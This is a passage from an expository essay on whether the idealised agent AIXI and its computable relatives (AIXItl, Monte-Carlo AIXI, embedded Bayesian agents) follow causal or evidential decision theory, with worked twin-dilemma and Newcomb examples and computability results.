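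Wyeth observes that Self-AIXI is less distinct from the evidential agents when all the hypotheses may use a reflective oracle. The joint mixture then agrees, up to a constant factor, with the product of separate mixtures over policies and environments. The joint mixture's forecasts of percepts count as one more environment, so they already have some weight in Self-AIXI's mixture. In Wyeth's account, Self-AIXI can approximately learn that it is embedded in its environment, and self-reflective AIXI can learn that it is not. The prior still affects what each agent does early on. No such agreement holds for ordinary AIXI, as the copying environment shows.

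### Embedded agents and their equilibria

Meulemans and colleagues, including Hutter, develop the evidential approach furthest. Their embedded Bayesian agents assign probabilities to possible universes and update them on their own actions as well as their percepts. Such an agent could still follow CDT by intervening on its action and updating its beliefs about universes on percepts alone. Meulemans and colleagues choose the evidential rule instead because it opens ways to cooperate that CDT does not, and because it resembles current foundation models, which estimate conditional probabilities and do not easily allow interventions.

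Neither reason would persuade a causal decision theorist. CDT's defenders regard cooperating with a twin as irrational, and a choice that is easy to compute is not necessarily right. Most people also reject EDT's answer to the toxoplasmosis problem, which this rule shares.

The authors measure how closely a universe ties the agent's policy π to its environment ν by comparing the universe's prior weight with the weight it would have if the two were independent:

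$$S=\log\frac{w(\pi,\nu)}{w(\pi)\,w(\nu)}$$

In the twin game, each universe has a weight of 1/2. Under independence, the weight would be 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, so S is 1 bit using base-2 logarithms. If S is zero for every universe, the agent behaves like an ordinary agent that models only its environment.

They argue that a preference for short programs produces such ties by itself. The description of a universe with two identical agents has to include the agent's program only once, so that universe is simpler than one with two unrelated agents of similar complexity. They prove that a Solomonoff prior over universes always ties the agent's policy to its environment to some degree. AIXI also prefers short programs, but its programs do not have to specify its policy, so tying the policy to the environment does not make them shorter.

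One of their examples shows how the evidential rule works when the agent is unsure whether it faces a copy. Two identical agents play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, and each cares only about the current round. Each initially assigns probability α to the other being an exact copy, and otherwise assumes the other's policy is drawn independently from the same prior. Policies are deterministic. Let m_k be the prior probability that a policy would defect in each of the first k rounds if its opponent did too.

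After k rounds of mutual defection, the copy hypothesis has weight αm_k, since only one policy had to defect every time. The alternative has weight (1 − α)m_k², since two separate policies had to. The probability that the other is a copy is therefore

$$p_k=\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+(1-\alpha)\,m_k}$$

If the other agent is a copy, cooperating earns 2 instead of 1. If it is not a copy, cooperating earns 1 less than defecting, whatever the other agent does. So the agent cooperates once p_k exceeds 1/2, which is the same as the paper's condition that α exceeds m_k/(1 + m_k).

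Suppose, for example, that α is 0.1 and that m_k halves with each of the first four rounds.

| Rounds of mutual defection so far | m_k | Probability of facing a copy | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.10 | Defect |
| 1 | 1/2 | 0.18 | Defect |
| 2 | 1/4 | 0.31 | Defect |
| 3 | 1/8 | 0.47 | Defect |
| 4 | 1/16 | 0.64 | Cooperate |

Both agents switch to cooperation in the fifth round and keep cooperating, since every further match makes it more likely that the opponent is a copy. If m_k never fell below 0.2, the agents would cooperate only if α exceeded 1/6, so with α at 0.1 they would defect forever. An agent that had the same beliefs but intervened on its action would defect forever, even after becoming certain that it faced a copy, because the copy's next move is already fixed in each universe.

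With these payoffs, AIXI would also cooperate in a final round if programs that copy its action had more than half the weight and the twin's move was fixed in the other programs. But it would cooperate because it believed that its action determines its twin's.

The authors define new kinds of equilibrium to describe where embedded agents end up. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is the best one by its own evidential beliefs, and nothing that happens contradicts those beliefs. The authors prove that their agents approach this state in repeated games if each agent's prior gives some weight to the universe it inhabits. An embedded equilibrium adds a shared account of how the players' policies are related, so everyone agrees on what a deviation would indicate.

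Mutual cooperation in a single round illustrates the definition. If both players are certain to cooperate, defection has probability zero, so one cannot condition on it. The definition therefore uses beliefs in which both cooperate with probability 1 − ε and both defect with probability ε, and lets ε shrink to zero. However small ε is, defecting indicates that the other player defects too, so defecting is worth 1 and cooperating is worth 2. Mutual cooperation is therefore an embedded equilibrium, although it is not a Nash equilibrium.

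The result depends on the agent's beliefs about outcomes that never occur. Suppose the small probability ε goes instead to the agent defecting while the other player cooperates. Defecting is then worth 3, and mutual cooperation is no longer an equilibrium. Both sets of beliefs fit a record of unbroken cooperation equally well. The paper chooses between them by assuming a known relation between the players, such as genetic kinship or a designer's decision to have an agent play against itself. AIXI's beliefs about actions it never takes are equally hard to test.

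### Where the causal character comes from

The table shows what each agent would do in the twin game if agents with a self-model considered only the two equally likely universes and agents without one considered only the two corresponding environments.

| Agent | Models its own actions | Its action is evidence about the twin | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI and reflective AIXI | No | No | Defect |
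| Self-AIXI | Yes | No | Defect |
| One-shot CDT agents with a reflective oracle | Yes | No | Defect |
| Embedded agent that intervenes on its action | Yes | No | Defect |
| Joint AIXI | Yes | Yes | Cooperate |
| Self-reflective AIXI | Yes | Yes | Cooperate |
| Embedded agent that conditions on its action | Yes | Yes | Cooperate |

In the table, whether an agent cooperates or defects depends only on whether the action it is considering can change its beliefs about its twin. Three of the agents that model their own actions still defect, so AIXI's lack of a self-model does not by itself explain why it is causal. Its planning does not explain this either, since joint AIXI plans in the same way and cooperates.

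A CDT agent with a self-model prevents this by intervening on its action, and Self-AIXI prevents it by treating its policy and its environment as independent. AIXI needs neither step because its hypotheses give no probabilities to actions. Hutter chose this design for mathematical reasons unrelated to the dispute between CDT and EDT. Wyeth and Hutter say that the difficulty of proving anything about joint AIXI justifies Hutter's decision to build a separate mixture for environments.

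AIXI's design allows it to make choices that CDT's defenders would not. Meulemans and colleagues point out that an embedded agent's forecasts of percepts can always be treated as a single environment. In the twin game that environment is the copying program, so an AIXI that gave it most of the weight would make the same choice as the embedded agent while keeping its own weights fixed.

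## Can an uncomputable agent be an implementation?

Even if AIXI's formula is causal, nobody can run it, and Freeman allowed that people might not count it as an implementation. "Implementation" can mean at least four things: an instance of a theory, whose formula is a special case of the theory's; a full specification, which fixes the right action after every history whether or not anyone can work it out; a procedure that can be run, which is a program that always finishes and outputs the right action; or an approximation that can be run, which finishes with an action close to the right one.

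### Which meaning would answer Dai?

Dai concluded that nobody could implement CDT even if they wanted to, because CDT is not well enough defined. An instance of CDT refutes neither the conclusion nor the reason. A full specification removes the reason, at least for one version of CDT, but only a procedure that can be run refutes the conclusion outright. An approximation refutes a weaker form of the conclusion, provided that the agent being approximated follows CDT.

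If someone supplies the causal graph and its probabilities, a few lines of code can calculate P(e|do(a)) for each action and pick the best one, as in the toxoplasmosis problem. But Dai was discussing an AI built on CDT, and such an AI would have to find the graph itself. Causal decision theorists have no agreed causal probability function, so a counterexample has to supply one as well as a rule for acting on it. AIXI supplies both, but no computer can calculate its probabilities.

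### How far is AIXI beyond a computer?

In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Jan Leike and Hutter place AIXI in the arithmetical hierarchy, which ranks problems by how far they are beyond ordinary computation. At level 1, a program finishes with the right answer. At level 2, a program can only keep revising its answer, which eventually converges on the right one, but the program never indicates when this has happened. Mathematicians call these problems limit computable. A computer could solve them outright if it had a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any given program will ever stop. Level 3 requires an oracle for programs that themselves use a halting oracle, and level 4 requires an oracle for programs that use the level 3 oracle.

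AIXI is not at level 1 for any universal Turing machine, meaning that no program can compute its policy. To prove this, Leike and Hutter suppose that such a program exists. An environment program could then run it, giving a reward of 0 as long as the agent does what AIXI would do, and a reward of 1 in every cycle from the agent's first departure onwards. This environment has some positive weight w in the universal mixture. As AIXI acts in it, its expected average reward falls towards the true value of 0, but departing from the policy is always worth at least w. Once AIXI expects less than w from continuing, it must depart from its own policy, which is a contradiction.

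The uncomputability result needs qualifying when AIXI has a fixed lifetime. With finitely many actions and percepts, there are only finitely many distinct policies over, say, 1,000 cycles. One of them is AIXI's, so there is a finite table of AIXI's answers that a computer could follow. But no program can produce the right table for every lifetime, and a table is of little use unless somebody can find it.

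The table shows the level that is enough for each version of AIXI. A near-optimal agent always gets within a chosen tolerance of the best expected reward.

| Version | Exact choices | Near-optimal choices |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed lifetime | 3 | 2 |
| Endless horizon with discounting, original definition | 4 | 3 |
| Endless horizon with discounting, recursive definition | 3 | 2 |
| Known computable environment that never stops | 2 | 1 |

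These are upper limits. Leike and Hutter also prove that, for some universal machines, even near-optimal choices are uncomputable, and that under the original definition with an infinite horizon, such choices are not limit computable either. For exact choices with a fixed lifetime, Leike and Hutter show only that level 3 is enough and level 1 is not.

Ties between actions account for one of the levels. If two actions have exactly the same value, a program's estimates of them may keep changing order forever, so the program may never settle on one action. Hutter wrote in 2003 that an algorithm exists whose outputs eventually converge to AIXI's exact action, which is true when one action is strictly best but can fail when there are ties. A near-optimal agent avoids the problem because it can choose either action.

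The original definition for an endless horizon adds another level because it counts rewards only in futures where the percepts never stop. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and ends the interaction, while another gives 0.01 and is followed by endless cycles with no reward. Under the original definition, the agent chooses the second action. Under the recursive definition, which adds up rewards cycle by cycle, as V(h) does, it chooses the first. Both definitions fit Lewis's formula, but the original gives the agent a strange utility function, in which ending the interaction cancels the rewards it has already received.

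Accepting near-optimal choices makes it harder to recognise CDT by its verdicts. Suppose an agent faces Newcomb's problem in its last cycle, and its rewards run from 0 to 1, with 1 standing for $1,001,000. The extra $1,000 for taking both boxes is then worth about 0.001. An agent with a tolerance of 0.01 may take either option, even if it is certain that the contents are fixed. It reliably takes both boxes only if its tolerance is below 0.001. Leike and Hutter show that the tolerance can shrink towards zero over time, at any computable rate, without raising the level.

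### Acting by a deadline

A limit-computable agent has an anytime algorithm, which one can interrupt at any moment for a provisional answer. That answer is close to the right one if the algorithm has run long enough, but nobody knows how long is enough.

Such an algorithm could estimate the universal mixture by running every program in parallel and adding up the weights of those that have reproduced the history so far. This total can only rise as slower programs finish reproducing the history. But a posterior weight is one such total divided by another, so its estimate can rise or fall.

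Suppose two programs fit an agent's history before Newcomb's problem. An empty-box program reproduces the history in a second, and a matching program that is 5 bits longer takes a year. During that year, the agent estimates the matching program's weight as zero and takes both boxes. Afterwards the weight is 1/33, far above the threshold of 1/1000, and the agent takes one box. While it waits, it cannot tell whether such a slow program exists. An agent with a deadline therefore relies on the faster programs, and its beliefs about what its action influences may differ from AIXI's.

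Leike and Hutter argue that any ideal of a perfect agent should be at least limit computable, because otherwise it would be "useless to guide practical research". Limit computability is a reasonable standard for an ideal that researchers try to approach, but it does not help an agent that has to act today. Hutter wrote in 2003 that convergence is "extremely slow" and that this kind of computability has no direct practical use.

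### Relatives that can run

The simplest way to make AIXI computable is to restrict its mixture to environments whose programs are at most l bits long and take at most t steps per cycle. The agent still plans by expectimax. With two actions, two percepts and a horizon of ten cycles, it must evaluate about a million possible futures. If l is 100, it must run about 10^30 programs on each of them. Hutter calls such an agent practically useless. He adds that even if its computation time did not grow with the number of programs, it would be only as good as a brute-force chess player, which plays very poorly in any reasonable time.

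Although this agent is impractical, it matters to Dai's challenge. It always finishes computing, its programs take actions as inputs, and its weights stay fixed while it compares actions. It exactly maximises expected reward under narrower beliefs than AIXI's, so it is more than an approximation. CDT does not require an agent to consider every computable environment. If AIXI is an instance of CDT, so is this agent, and a large enough computer could run it.

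In AIXItl, Hutter's better-known computable version, the candidate programs are policies rather than environments. In each cycle, a candidate outputs an action and a claim about how much reward it will earn. Before the first cycle, AIXItl generates every proof up to a chosen length. It keeps only candidates of length at most l that are proved never to claim more than their expected reward under the universal mixture. In each cycle, it runs these candidates for up to t steps, treats any that has not produced an output as claiming zero, and takes the action of the candidate with the highest claim.

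Hutter proves that AIXItl always claims at least as much reward as any candidate that meets the same limits and has a short enough proof. Each cycle takes time proportional to t × 2^l. The search for proofs takes far longer, and he thinks a direct implementation is possible at best for toy environments.

AIXItl passes over good policies when too little of their reward can be proved. If one policy would get a reward of 10 but only 4 can be proved, and another would get 6 and 5 can be proved, AIXItl follows the second. A policy may also perform badly when it has to continue another policy's plan, like a chess player taking over someone else's game.

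AIXItl need not run any environment programs when it chooses an action, so its calculation in each cycle may contain nothing that looks causal. A candidate program could reach its action by evidential reasoning or by a lucky guess. The standard that the candidates' claims must meet still has the causal feature, because a policy's expected reward under the universal mixture is defined by environments that take the policy's actions as inputs.

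The third relative has been run. Leike and Hutter mention that AIXI has inspired "some impressive applications", and cite *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2011), by Joel Veness, Hutter and three colleagues. The paper's agent replaces the environment programs with context trees, which predict the next bit of a percept from a limited number of the history's most recent bits. It averages over all trees up to a fixed depth, giving simpler ones more weight. It samples possible futures at random, concentrating on promising actions, rather than working through every future.

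The agent therefore cannot handle environments in which older events matter, and it may miss the best action. But without knowing the rules, it learned several small problems by trial and error, including tic-tac-toe and a three-card version of poker, and it improved at a version of Pac-Man in which it saw only part of the maze.

The context trees use past and present actions to predict percepts but never predict the actions, so this agent's calculation keeps AIXI's causal feature. Like AIXI, it cannot distinguish an effect of its actions from a correlation that holds no matter which actions it tries.

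| Agent | Can a computer run it? | What it gives up | Where actions are inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | No | Nothing | In its environment programs |
| Expectimax with a limited mixture | In principle | Long or slow environments | In its environment programs |
| AIXItl | In principle | Policies without short proofs | In the standard for its claims |
| Monte Carlo version | Yes | Distant events and exact planning | In its context trees |

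### What the definition leaves open

Hutter describes AIXI as "parameter-free", but in the same paper he discusses "minor parameters", which are the agent's lifetime and its sets of possible actions and percepts. He thinks large enough sets would serve every purpose. Someone also has to choose the universal Turing machine, the value of stopping and a rule for breaking ties between actions. Hutter suggests choosing the alphabetically first action, and Leike and Hutter note that the choice can be arbitrary because tied actions have equal value.

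The choice of universal machine was the most contentious issue in the forum exchange. It was the fourth problem on Tyler's list, though he thought it serious only for someone who claimed, as Hutter does, that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible. Freeman agreed that rational agents with different programming languages could disagree about probabilities, but he did not see this as a defect, because he thought any practical solution would require some arbitrary choices, including the language.

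Freeman's answer meets the objection that AIXI isn't specific enough. AIXI's definition describes a family of agents, and once someone fixes the open choices, it determines an action after every history. But members of the family can choose differently in cases as central to CDT as Newcomb's problem.

### Choices or calculation as the test

Whether a runnable variant of AIXI counts as an implementation of CDT also depends on whether one identifies an agent's decision theory by its choices across many problems or by the structure of its calculation. The two tests can give different results. An agent that followed the finite table of AIXI's answers would make exactly AIXI's choices for a whole lifetime without comparing expected rewards.

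In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) work out both tests for six theories. An ordinary causal graph of Newcomb's problem has a decision D, a prediction P and a utility U. A mechanised graph adds a node for each of these, representing the mechanism that determines it. The mechanism for D is the agent's decision rule, D̃. The prediction depends on this rule because the predictor has studied how the agent decides.

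In this graph, EDT conditions on D, which is evidence about the decision rule and so about the prediction. CDT intervenes on D, which cuts the arrow from D̃ to D, so the decision carries no information about the prediction. Functional decision theory (FDT), in which an agent chooses how every instance of its decision function should behave, intervenes on D̃. FDT also uses a logical version of causation, in which changing the agent's rule also changes an identical twin's rule. A theory is updateless if it selects a decision rule without conditioning on the agent's observations, O, and updateful if it selects an action and conditions on them.

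MacDermott and colleagues apply the theories to Newcomb's problem, the twin prisoner's dilemma and a transparent version of Newcomb's problem, in which the agent can see into both boxes. In this version, the predictor puts in the million only if it expects the agent to take just one box after seeing the money.

| Theory | Expected utility | Newcomb | Transparent | Twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | $E[U\mid D,O]$ | One box | Both | Cooperate |
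| CDT | $E[U\mid do(D),O]$, physical causation | Both | Both | Defect |
| Updateful FDT | $E[U\mid do(D),O]$, logical causation | One box | Both | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | $E[U\mid \tilde D]$ | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | $E[U\mid do(\tilde D)]$, physical causation | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | $E[U\mid do(\tilde D)]$, logical causation | One box | One box | Cooperate |

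The six calculations produce only four patterns of choice. EDT and updateful FDT agree on all three problems, as do updateless EDT and FDT, so an observer would need further problems to tell the theories in each pair apart.

The test by choices has a deeper weakness for AIXI, because AIXI's pattern of choices depends on which programs have the most weight. If nearly all the weight is on programs with fixed contents and a fixed twin, AIXI shows CDT's pattern. If matching and copying programs have enough weight, it shows the pattern of EDT and updateful FDT, since it still takes both boxes in the transparent version after seeing the money (unless programs that stop dominate). A CDT agent with the same beliefs would make the same choices, so an observer can identify an agent's theory from its choices only if they already know its beliefs.

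The test by calculation gets further than that. AIXI's weights depend on its history, so its calculation is updateful, and only the first three theories in the table remain. MacDermott and colleagues do not discuss AIXI, and their method would need two facts about it to narrow the list any more.

The first question is whether an environment program's response to an action represents an intervention. AIXI's own hypotheses include no causes of the action, so conditioning on it and intervening on it give the same result, and the answer has to come from how AIXI obtains its beliefs. According to MacDermott and colleagues, one could estimate the probabilities that CDT needs by assigning actions at random to similar agents, from outside, so that no predictor could have foreseen the assignment. EDT needs only records of what such agents chose and what happened to them. AIXI learns from its own choices,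 which a good predictor does foresee. Against such a predictor, AIXI has the kind of data that suits EDT but uses them as if they came from a randomised experiment.

The second is what setting the action changes. CDT and updateful FDT share the expression E[U|do(D),O] and differ only in whether the intervention is physical or logical. A program that writes AIXI's action only onto its own output wires treats the action as a physical event. The copying program also writes the action into the twin's move, as a logical intervention would. The universal mixture contains both kinds of program, so AIXI's formula does not determine whether the intervention is physical or logical.
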